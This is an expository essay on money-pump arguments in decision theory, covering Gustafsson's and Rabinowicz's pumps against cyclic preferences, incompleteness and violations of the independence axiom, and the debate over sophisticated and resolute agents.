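# Money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, and agents that keep to their plans

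## Preferences, decision trees and the form of a money-pump argument

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and preferences. Within it, a money-pump argument is meant to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational because an agent that has them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Dutch-book arguments apply a similar idea to degrees of belief. The preferences targeted by money-pump arguments break the rules of expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks uncertain options by the value of their possible results, each weighted by its probability. One of these rules, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Another, independence, requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are combined with the same chance of the same third option. Critics answer that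 an agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it, and much of the dispute is about whether a rational agent may do so.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the first example of this kind in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. Mr. S. can choose among three university posts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference outweighs rank. The head of department offers to move him from C to B for a small fee, and Mr. S. pays $25. He pays another $25 to move from B to A. The head of department then offers to move him from A to C. A third payment of $25 would return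 Mr. S. to the post he started with, $75 poorer, and the same trades could then be repeated.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the method, retells the story with a dean who charges $20 a trade. The candidate starts with the full professorship, trades from A to C to B and back to A, and loses $60. Davidson and colleagues took a rational choice to be one to which the agent prefers no alternative, and pointed out that Mr. S. cannot make such a choice because whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Their case did not rest on the lost money, and Gustafsson finds it unclear whether they meant to show exploitation at all. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips introduced the name "money pump" ten years after Davidson and colleagues' paper.

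The story proves little because Mr. S. does not know what the head of department will offer next, so he may lose money only because the head is better informed. A money pump in the strict sense is a decision problem that the agent knows in full beforehand, but in which its preferences still lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

### Prospects, preferences and sourings

A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, for instance an even chance of job A or job B, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome. The basic relation between prospects is weak preference: X ≿ Y means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. Two further relations follow by definition:

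- strict preference, X ≻ Y: the agent has X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X;
- indifference, X ∼ Y: the agent has both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement about which option is better or more desirable. On this view, preferences explain choices but are distinct from them. Many economists hold instead that preferences merely represent what an agent chooses or would choose.

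A souring of X, written X⁻, is a prospect just like X except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. For an agent who cares about money, the full professorship minus $20 is a souring of the full professorship. Money is a convenient example, but an agent who doesn't care about it does nothing irrational in giving it away, so a money pump for that agent would have to take something the agent does care about.

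The arguments also need a fee small enough that the agent will pay it. Gustafsson therefore assumes that whenever a rational agent strictly prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X with X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y, so the agent would give up a little to get X. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never being willing to pay for anything. Since even the smallest coin could be too much, Gustafsson suggests charging the fee with a low probability instead, so that the exploiter gains only some of the time but still risks nothing.

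### The four axioms and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Let XpY stand for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. The standard axioms of expected utility theory are then these, for all prospects X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same probability, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
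- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. A good enough chance of the best prospect beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance does not.

Each axiom excludes preferences that people might well have. Someone violates completeness if they cannot say how an apple compares with an orange but are not indifferent between them. Such a person still cannot rank the orange against the apple minus a penny, whereas someone who was indifferent would now prefer the orange. Mr. S. violates transitivity. For independence, Gustafsson describes a person who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing, but who prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing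 mixed into both sides. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however slight, for the extra bar.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what follows if an agent obeys rules of this kind. Write X(o) for the probability that prospect X gives to outcome o. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

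X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·Y(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes. The agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of u, its utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates where the numbers come from with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must have 3/4. With 1 and 5 at the ends of the scale it would have 4. The zero point and the unit are free, so u is unique only up to a change of the form a·u + b with a positive, and everything else about it is fixed by the preferences.

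This theorem establishes only that preferences which satisfy the axioms have a certain mathematical form. It does not involve trades, losses or exploitation, and it gives no reason to obey the axioms. The theorem implies only that an agent that violates independence has no utility function of the required kind. Anyone who wants to conclude that such an agent is irrational has to argue for the axioms separately.

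Gustafsson tries to do this with a money pump for each axiom, in the order above, and the later arguments rely on the earlier ones. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence, in the form stated here, assumes both completeness and transitivity. For continuity he has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment but must accept an arbitrarily small chance of having to give something up in return.

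### Decision trees and backward induction

A decision tree shows a series of choices and chance events in the order they may occur. The agent chooses which branch to follow at a choice node, while an event outside its control, such as a coin toss, determines the branch at a chance node. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent could reach while following it. Each plan therefore has a prospect, which is the probability distribution over outcomes the agent would face by carrying it out.

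Suppose Mr. S. has the same preferences as before, holds job A, and faces this small tree, in which no one charges him anything.

```
node 1 ---- keep A -----> A
   |
   +------- give up A --> node 2 ---- take B --> B
                             |
                             +------- take C --> C
```

He has three plans, which lead to A, B and C. To solve the tree by backward induction, he starts at the end. At node 2 he would choose B over C, because he prefers it. At node 1, then, giving up A means getting B, and since he prefers A to B, he keeps A. The reasoning assumes that his preferences stay the same throughout, that he would choose rationally at node 2, and that at node 1 he knows this.

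If the tree includes a chance node, the only extra step is to weight each outcome by its probability. Suppose a coin toss follows the decision to give up A, where heads leads to node 2 and tails gives A back to him. Giving up A then amounts to an even chance of B or A, which can't turn out better than A and may turn out worse, so he keeps A again.

Mr. S. prefers C to A, and he could get C by giving up A and then turning down B. He does not adopt this plan because he expects that he would take B at node 2. Decision theorists call such an agent sophisticated because it adopts only plans it expects to carry out.

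The prediction about node 2 depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from it. Only B and C remain at node 2, so under this principle Mr. S.'s choice should not depend on whether he once had A or arrived firmly intending to take C. Someone who rejects the principle can say that these facts do matter. A resolute agent carries out its adopted plan even where it would otherwise choose differently. It gives up A, refuses B and ends with C, which it prefers to the A that the sophisticated agent keeps.

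Gustafsson assumes Separability while arguing for the axioms and defends it only afterwards. Separability will be the central issue in the dispute over money pumps, because it justifies the agent's predictions about its own later choices, and in a money pump those predictions lead the agent to pay.

### The general argument

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) describes the classic money-pump argument against cyclic preferences as having two steps. The first is that such preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, and the second is that an agent open to exploitation cannot be rational. Critics have disputed both steps. Gustafsson's version of the argument has three premises.

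1. Unexploitability. Suppose that an agent knows its decision problem and prefers X to the souring X⁻. Suppose also that it has a plan that leads to X, the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers, and another plan that leads to X⁻. Then it is irrational for the agent to follow the plan that leads to X⁻.
2. Preferential Invulnerability. If there is a possible situation in which certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation.
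3. There is a possible situation in which preferences that break the axiom force an agent to follow the plan that leads to X⁻.

It follows that preferences that violate the axiom are irrational, whatever situation the agent is in. The third premise relies on decision trees. Each axiom needs its own tree, for which backward induction and Decision-Tree Separability must together imply that the agent will pay.

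Unexploitability would be too strong without the clause about walking away. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money to what it holds, but must give it all back and pay a fee if it accepts every one. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later. If passing up a sure gain were enough to make an agent irrational, then preferring more money to less would be irrational. Paying an exploiter for what one already had is a narrower failing, and Gustafsson argues that agents who obey expected utility theory and use foresight avoid it even when the offers never end.

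The premises also place the fault in the agent's preferences. An agent that predicts its own later choices may be doing the best it can when it pays at the first node, and Gustafsson grants that this choice seems rational given the preferences. He objects to the preferences because they prevent the agent from carrying out the plan of walking away.

Few people meet a department head who knows their preferences and trades on them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think it unlikely that it ever will, and so see no reason to give up preferences it is otherwise happy with. Gustafsson replies that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situation it happens to be in. Two agents with the same preferences should not differ in rationality because only one of them has met an exploiter. He compares this with the debate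 about moral luck, which asks whether a person can be more or less to blame because of events outside their control.

The reply is good if the argument tests whether an agent's preferences fit together. It also does not imply that every preference that could turn out badly is irrational. If an eccentric fined people for liking apples, a person who paid the fine would violate no requirement of rationality, so Preferential Invulnerability would not apply. The reply is much less useful to someone who wants to know how an agent will fare. Gustafsson does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. He describes the possibility of the pump as a separate and substantial assumption, which one could reject if some outcomes cannot occur in the order that the tree requires.

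## The money pump against cyclic preferences

Mr. S.'s preferences over the full (A), associate (B) and assistant (C) professorships form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Suppose that he holds A and that the head of department announces three offers in advance, at $25 each: C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, then A in exchange for B. The offers stop as soon as Mr. S. refuses one. The fees are too small to reverse any of his preferences, so

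A − $75 ≻ B − $50 ≻ C − $25 ≻ A,

where A − $75 is the full professorship with $75 less in his pocket.

```
node 1 -- keep A --> A
   |
   +-- pay $25 for C --> node 2 -- keep C --> C − $25
                            |
                            +-- pay $25 for B --> node 3 -- keep B --> B − $50

|

+-- pay $25 for A --> A − $75
```

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would make. If Mr. S. is myopic, he trades at every node, because each time he prefers what he would get to what he would give up. He finishes with A − $75 when he could have kept A. A naive agent picks a plan with an attractive result but does not ask whether it will carry the plan out. If Mr. S. is naive, he may do no better. He could plan to get B by trading twice, and then find at node 3 that he would rather pay for A.

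He avoids the pump if he uses backward induction. At node 3 he would choose A − $75 over B − $50, so trading at node 2 would leave him with A − $75. He prefers C − $25 to that, so he would stop at node 2. Trading at node 1 would therefore leave him with C − $25, which he prefers to A. So he trades once and stops, having paid $25 only for a post that he could not have had for free.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gives a general reason why this standard pump cannot exploit an agent with foresight, however long the cycle. The agent can keep A by refusing the first offer. It correctly predicts where it will end up if it trades, so it makes the first trade only if it prefers that result to A, and it does not prefer A minus a fee to A. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that a person who sees what is coming will stop trading, and this became the common view. Rabinowicz defended it in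 1995, two years before he found a pump that works even against agents with foresight.

### Repeated offers

The standard pump fails because a single refusal ends it. In Rabinowicz's version, the exploiter is persistent. In each of exactly three rounds, the head of department offers Mr. S. the next post in the cycle for $25, and if he refuses, the head repeats the offer in the next round. Mr. S.'s final position depends only on how many trades he makes, and the table shows the calculation from the last round to the first.

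| Round | Trades already made | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | C − $25 | A | accept |
| 3 | 1 | B − $50 | C − $25 | accept |
| 3 | 2 | A − $75 | B − $50 | accept |
| 2 | 0 | B − $50 | C − $25 | accept |
| 2 | 1 | A − $75 | B − $50 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | A − $75 | B − $50 | accept |

In round 3 he always trades, since no more offers will follow. He can therefore see in the earlier rounds that refusing only reduces the total by one trade, and each time he prefers the result of the extra trade. He makes all three trades and ends up in the post he started with, $75 poorer. To keep A he would have to refuse three times, and he knows that he would not. Rabinowicz proves the same result for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the accumulated fees never reverse a preference. Sobel's *Money Pumps* (2001) agrees that backward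 induction protects the agent from the first pump but makes it lose money in the second, and adds that an agent able to keep to a plan would be safe.

The pump needs the strong assumption that the agent will stay rational, and go on trusting its own rationality, even after it has acted irrationally. Gustafsson shows this with a case like the following. Suppose Mr. S. predicts that if he made the first trade, he would foolishly refuse the other two and be left with C − $25, and that if he refused the first trade, he would accept the other two and get B − $50. He prefers B − $50, so on these predictions he should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would be irrational, so the foolish refusals would occur only after a mistake, and his predictions are consistent with his choosing rationally until he makes one. An agent that has just made a mistake may have good reason to expect another.

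Rabinowicz replied that in short pumps, an agent that starts out firmly convinced of its own rationality can explain one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, objects that this leaves out agents whose conviction is weaker, and he offers a pump that does not use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers her three trades in turn, each for a small fee: strawberry for her vanilla, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. Whatever she does about the other two offers, accepting the first gives her an extra pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and the fee, and she prefers the strawberry. The same holds for the second and third trades. If she makes all three, she has one pint of each flavour again and less money.

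This argument by dominance has a narrower reach. It requires goods that come in units, and preferences between flavours that stay the same however much ice cream Jones already has. Dougherty concedes that it does not apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive over larger holdings. The argument also requires that accepting one trade does not causally affect whether Jones accepts the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that stable preferences do not guarantee this, because an irrational choice now could make her less rational later. They also reject a pump by John Cantwell in which the agent, whatever it does first, pays for something it could have had for free. They object that the agent may start with A and end with B or C minus a fee, which it might prefer to A, and that the exploiter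 may have to give up something valuable to collect the money.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own solution is to reverse the order of the offers and end the series when Mr. S. accepts an offer instead of when he refuses one. He again starts with A. Let A⁻ be A minus $25, and suppose that he pays only if he accepts the first offer.

```
node 1 -- pay $25 and keep A --> A⁻
   |
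   +-- refuse --> node 2 -- trade A for B --> B
                     |
                     +-- refuse --> node 3 -- trade A for C --> C

|

+-- refuse --> A
```

At node 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing at node 2 would therefore get him C, so he would take B, which he prefers to C. Refusing at node 1 would therefore get him B. Since he prefers A⁻ to B, he pays $25 at node 1 to keep the post he already had, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

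This pump relies on a weaker assumption about the agent's trust in its own rationality, because every move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence of choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without an irrational move. They then argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose that it is rational to refuse at node 1 and also at node 2. Then Mr. S. reaches node 3 with his rationality intact and would take C there. At node 2 he knows this, and he could have B, which he prefers. So refusing at node 2 is irrational after all.
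2. Suppose, then, only that it is rational to refuse at node 1. At node 2 he is still rational, and by the first step he would take B. At node 1 he knows this, and he could have A⁻, which he prefers. So refusing at node 1 is irrational too.

If he expects to take B at node 2, paying is the better choice by his own preferences. Nothing in the assumptions implies that paying is also irrational, which would leave him with no rational move.

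The same proof does not work for repeated offers. To show that refusing the first offer is irrational, we would have to compare the results of refusing and accepting. But accepting leads to two further choices, and if accepting were irrational, we could not infer how the agent would make them. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting leads only to A⁻. Rabinowicz had earlier maintained that no tree with this feature could exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, so the new pump corrected his own view.

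The loss can also be large. Suppose that between neighbouring posts in the cycle, Mr. S. would always pay one cent more for the one he prefers, however much both cost. The first offer is A for $1,000,000.02. If he refuses, the next is B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent, with A for free if he refuses everything. He prefers each offer to the one after it, so he accepts the first. A longer cycle, X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁, needs only more nodes, with the exploiter offering X₁ minus a fee, then X₂, and so on up to Xₙ.

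### From cycles to transitivity

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. If its preferences are complete, a violation that involves three prospects takes one of these forms:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the cycle already discussed;
- A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, with one indifference;
- A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, with two.

Examples of the last form are easy to find. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between two lumps of sugar (C) and either one (B) or three (A), but who can tell one from three and prefers three. The Upfront Money Pump does not work on this person because they are indifferent between A and C at node 3, so they need not give up A. Gustafsson offers two ways to turn such preferences into a strict cycle, which the pump can then exploit.

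The first uses sourings to break the ties. Suppose the coffee drinker also cares about money and would pay two cents for three lumps instead of one, so that A − 2¢ ≻ B. Since two lumps taste the same as three, free coffee with two lumps beats coffee with three lumps for two cents. It should do so by some margin, and if a cent falls within that margin, C − 1¢ ≻ A − 2¢. And since one lump tastes the same as two, B ≻ C − 1¢. The result is

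A − 2¢ ≻ B ≻ C − 1¢ ≻ A − 2¢.

If only C and A are tied, souring A is enough.

This route assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two prospects, making one even slightly worse will lead it to prefer the other. The assumption is a special case of transitivity, so anyone who doubts transitivity may doubt it too. A traveller could be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar, yet prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that an indifference which survives a fee behaves like an inability to compare the two trips, and that the money pump for completeness therefore applies to it.

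The second route uses gambles. Take three events, exactly one of which will happen, each with some positive probability, and let the agent choose between these:

| | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

All three forms of intransitivity have A ≻ B, B ≿ C and C ≿ A. G₁ therefore gives something better than G₂ in E₁ and something at least as good in the other two events. G₂ is likewise better than G₃ in one event and at least as good in the others, and so is G₃ compared with G₁. If an agent should prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in one that has a chance of happening, it must have G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ≻ G₁. The money pump can then use the gambles in place of A, B and C.

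The advantage of eventwise dominance over the first route is that it does not rule out the traveller's preferences by assumption. But, as Gustafsson acknowledges, it assumes part of what the later argument for independence is meant to establish. Mongin, who examined an earlier version of the argument, raises two further difficulties. The probabilities are the agent's own, so if the agent gives E₁ zero probability, the preference for G₁ over G₂ may disappear, which would break the cycle. An exploiter can spin a roulette wheel, but the agent may not believe that the wheel is fair, or that it works at all.

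The other difficulty Mongin raises is that preferences may depend on the events themselves. A climber chooses between three mountains without knowing how fit he will be in a year. If he is very fit, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is unfit, he will find all three equally dreadful. He will prefer some to others only if he is moderately fit and their heights differ enough. If the events are these three levels of fitness, the gambles produce a single strict preference and no cycle. It seems an exploiter could answer this example by using a coloured wheel to divide the moderately fit case into three parts, assigning the table's outcomes to those parts, and making the gambles identical in the other two cases. That would restore the cycle for a climber who trusts the wheel and doesn't care about its colours. Someone whose preferences changed with every such device would still avoid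 exploitation.

Both routes also rely on completeness. Without it, there would be a fourth form of violation that neither route excludes, in which an agent has A ≻ B ≻ C but cannot compare A with C. Gustafsson therefore argues for completeness first, with a separate pump. Suppose someone holds an apple and cannot rank it against an orange, even when either costs a cent or two. An exploiter makes her four offers, and the first one she accepts ends the series: keep the apple for one cent, keep it for two cents, swap it for the orange, or swap it for the orange and pay a cent. At the last offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing could leave her with the orange minus a cent and could not get her anything she prefers to the free orange, so if she is cautious she takes the orange. At the second, she is choosing between the apple minus two cents and the orange, so she might again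 accept or refuse. At the first, refusing could therefore leave her with the apple minus two cents and could not get her anything she prefers to the apple minus one cent, so she pays a cent to keep the apple she already had. This pump is less secure than the one for cycles because it needs the rule of caution. An agent that is certain how it would break its own ties may see no reason to be cautious. Gustafsson replies that his derivation of the rule assumes nothing about what the agent expects, and that a tie-breaking habit that bound its later choices would contradict Decision-Tree Separability.

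### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed has proposed that cyclic agents can avoid the Upfront Money Pump by self-regulation, without adopting a fixed plan. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any move that may lead by rational steps to a result it would reject if it chose directly among the results of all its available plans. No one who could have A would choose A⁻, so Mr. S. refuses to pay at node 1. He then takes B at node 2 and loses no money.

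Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent as well. At node 1 Mr. S. expects to end up with A⁻ if he accepts and B if he refuses. He prefers A⁻ to B, so in refusing he rejects the better of the two results he can expect. Ahmed replies that such agents still escape exploitation, even if they are irrational. That would matter to someone who wanted to protect them from loss, but Ahmed thereby concedes Gustafsson's conclusion that their preferences are irrational. A defender of self-regulation has to deny that agents should judge a move by the result they expect from it.

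Gustafsson also builds a pump that works on self-regulating agents. Let three events be equally likely, and let Mr. S. hold the first of these gambles:

| | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble he holds | A | B | C |
| The same gamble minus $25 | A − $25 | B − $25 | C − $25 |
| The gamble he gets by trading later | C − $50 | A − $50 | B − $50 |

The exploiter first offers to let him keep his gamble for $25 and be left alone. If he refuses, he learns which event has happened and may then exchange his post for the one in the bottom row of the same column. He would accept in every case, because he prefers C to A, A to B and B to C by more than $50. Refusing the first offer gives him equal chances of the three posts minus $50, while accepting gives him the same chances minus $25, so he pays the $25. Self-regulation does not help, because he expects one of these two results whatever he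 does, and he would reject either in a direct choice that included his original gamble.

### Whether an exploitable agent must be irrational

Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect cyclic agents but doubts that this makes them irrational, because preferences with bad consequences can still have good grounds. He borrows an example in which someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. For any two boxes, two of the colours look the same in both, and the shade of the third decides which box the person prefers. A different colour decides each comparison, so the preferences can form a cycle even though each seems reasonable by itself.

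Rabinowicz also describes a married couple with joint property. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, but her husband ranks z above y. An exploiter can let the wife trade x for y, then the husband y for z, then the wife z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's successive decisions may be uncoordinated in much the same way. Brian Hedden draws a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, and Gustafsson's reply to it also applies to the couple. The spouses lose because their preferences differ, but the agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every node and knows what it has already done, so one would expect it to coordinate with itself.

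The reply weakens the analogy with the couple but does not show that anything is wrong with the comparisons between the boxes. To conclude that something is wrong with them, one has to accept that Unexploitability is a requirement in its own right and that rational preferences never force an agent to break such a requirement. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave this question aside in their joint paper.

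### Endless series of offers

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because they could exploit even an agent that maximises expected utility. In the endless series of offers described earlier, an agent that accepts every offer has to return its winnings and pay a fee. Yet an agent that maximises expected utility seems to have a reason to accept each offer, and so to end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

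Gustafsson shows that foresight rules this out. Suppose that rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first node, it would predict that it would accept all the later offers, so its choice would effectively be between A⁻ and A. It would therefore refuse, which contradicts the supposition. To show that accepting every offer is not even permissible, he needs the further rule that an agent should not choose an option that could lead, by rational steps, to something worse than every result it could rationally reach from the alternative.

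Neither argument shows where the agent should stop. It can't end every such series at the first opportunity, because the exploiter could then begin with an offer to go away for slightly less than the final fee, and the agent would pay. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is to turn down that offer and walk away with A. He argues that any later stopping point would be arbitrary. An agent that had decided to stop after a googolplex of trades would have no reason to care about that decision once it got there, and would prefer to go on.

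The agent therefore gives up a sure gain, which Unexploitability permits. Gustafsson's answer depends on the assumption that an earlier decision no longer matters once the agent would rather depart from it. An agent that could pick an arbitrary stopping point and stick to it would leave with the money.

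## The money pump against violations of independence

Preferences that break independence are often easier to sympathise with than Mr. S.'s cycle. The agent in Gustafsson's example prefers $1M for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3M, but a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M. Let A be $1M for sure, B a 1/2 chance of $3M, and C $0. Mixing A and B with C, at probability p = 2/3, gives:

- ApC, a 2/3 chance of $1M;
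- BpC, a 2/3 chance of a 1/2 chance of $3M, which is a 1/3 chance of $3M.

The agent prefers A to B but BpC to ApC, which breaks independence.

A simple rule produces these preferences. Give $0, $1M and $3M the utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let the agent multiply the utility of a prize by a weight w(p) instead of its probability p, where

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65).

*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives axioms for weights of this form, with any exponent between 0 and 1. The weight is greater than the probability when p is below 1/e (about 0.37) and less than the probability when p is higher.

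| Prospect | Weight of the prize | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $1M for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 chance of $3M | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 chance of $3M | 0.345 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 chance of $1M | 0.573 | 0.57 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would be indifferent within each pair, since $3M has twice the utility of $1M and is half as likely. The weights make the agent prefer a certain $1M to a 1/2 chance of $3M, because going from certainty to 1/2 reduces the weight by more than half. They also make it prefer a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M, because going from 2/3 to 1/3 reduces the weight by less than half. Prelec recounts that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used nonlinear weights in 1979 to explain why people's preferences can change when both probabilities shrink by the same factor.

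### Paying to rule out a later swap

Suppose the agent holds BpC, and the gamble is resolved in two stages. The first is a draw with a 2/3 chance of success. If the draw succeeds, a fair coin toss decides whether the agent gets $3M, and if it fails, the agent gets nothing. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to go away for $1,000. If the agent declines and the draw succeeds, the exploiter will offer it $1M in exchange for the coin toss. The agent knows all this in advance.

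```
node 1 -- pay $1,000 --> draw succeeds (2/3) --> coin toss for $3M, less $1,000
   |                     draw fails (1/3) -----> $0, less $1,000
   |
   +-- decline --------> draw succeeds (2/3) --> node 2 -- swap ----> $1M
                         |                          |
                         |                          +-- decline --> coin toss for $3M
                         |
                         draw fails (1/3) -----> $0
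```

At node 2 the agent would swap, because $1M has a value of 1 and the coin toss only 0.91. Declining at node 1 would therefore give it a 2/3 chance of $1M, with a value of 0.57. Paying gives it a 1/3 chance of $3M, less $1,000, with a value just under 0.69, so it pays. It would pay up to about $142,000 if its utility were linear from $0 to $1M and from $1M to $3M, with the same slope below $0 as just above it.

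The agent could have kept its gamble for free by declining twice. The same draw and coin toss determine the outcome under both plans, so the plans can be compared state by state.

| | Pays at node 1 | Declines twice |
|---|---|---|
| Draw succeeds, agent wins the toss | $3M − $1,000 | $3M |
| Draw succeeds, agent loses the toss | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Draw fails | −$1,000 | $0 |

The agent loses $1,000 in every state, and the exploiter never has to pay the $1M. The agent loses because it likes the gamble only while the draw might still fail. Once the draw has succeeded, Decision-Tree Separability implies that the earlier chance of failure no longer matters to the choice. At node 1 the agent foresees this and pays to stop itself from swapping, so one could also see the fee as the price of a commitment.

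The argument requires no more trust in the agent's rationality than the Upfront Money Pump does. The agent has no further choices after paying or swapping, so the same proof by contradiction works. Gustafsson also needs Unexploitability, Preferential Invulnerability and the assumption that a strict preference remains after a small enough fee, but he does not need completeness or transitivity.

The argument can do without the fee if one accepts a stronger principle. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, removes node 1 and begins with the draw. Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan of keeping the coin toss to the plan of swapping, but if the draw succeeds, it prefers to swap. Whichever plan it follows, it acts against its preference at one of these points. The stronger principle is that a rational agent never follows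 a plan when it prefers the prospect of another available plan. If so, these preferences are irrational. Someone who thinks it harmless to change one's mind halfway will reject this principle, but the $1,000 loss in the version with the fee gives them a further reason to worry.

A naive agent would not pay in the tree above. It would decline at node 1, intending to keep the coin toss, but would then take the $1M. It does lose money if it starts with a 2/3 chance of $1M. The exploiter charges it $1,000 to exchange that chance for BpC and then, if the draw succeeds, offers the $1M back in return for the coin toss. The naive agent accepts both trades and is $1,000 poorer in every state.

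*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay in favour of dropping the axiom, describes a similar pump with a fee at each step. It concludes that a sophisticated agent is immune to money pumps because it never adopts a plan that it will later abandon. A sophisticated agent would refuse the first of these two trades, but it pays $1,000 in the earlier tree, where it carries out its plan exactly and still does worse in every state than if it had declined twice. The essay grants that a sophisticated agent may settle for a plan that is inferior from the initial standpoint, which is all that a money pump requires. Its other defence is to keep to the plan and decline the swap. This relies on Peter Hammond's theorem that independence follows if an agent both carries out its plans and considers only what is still possible.

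### The weak and strong forms of independence

So far the pump works only on agents whose preference reverses outright. It therefore supports a weaker principle than the axiom in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem:

- Weak form: if X ≻ Y, then it is not the case that YpZ ≻ XpZ.
- Strong form: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ.

An agent that prefers $1M to the coin toss but is indifferent between ApC and BpC satisfies the weak form and violates the strong one. It has no reason to pay at node 1, because it likes the BpC it already has just as much as the ApC it expects to get if it declines.

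The weak form is not enough for expected utility theory. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately implausible rule called Cancelling Utility Theory, which divides outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The value of a prospect is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak form. But it violates the strong form, because it ranks a good outcome above a neutral one yet is indifferent between them when each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, which gives both mixtures a value of zero.

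The exploiter can take advantage of an agent with this indifference by making the later offer slightly worse. Suppose the agent still prefers $999,000 (call this A⁻) to the coin toss. The argument has three steps.

1. A 2/3 chance of $1M is better than a 2/3 chance of $999,000, so ApC ≻ A⁻pC.
2. The agent is indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by transitivity BpC ≻ A⁻pC.
3. The agent now has A⁻ ≻ B but BpC ≻ A⁻pC, which violates the weak form, and the exploiter can use the original pump with $999,000 as the later offer.

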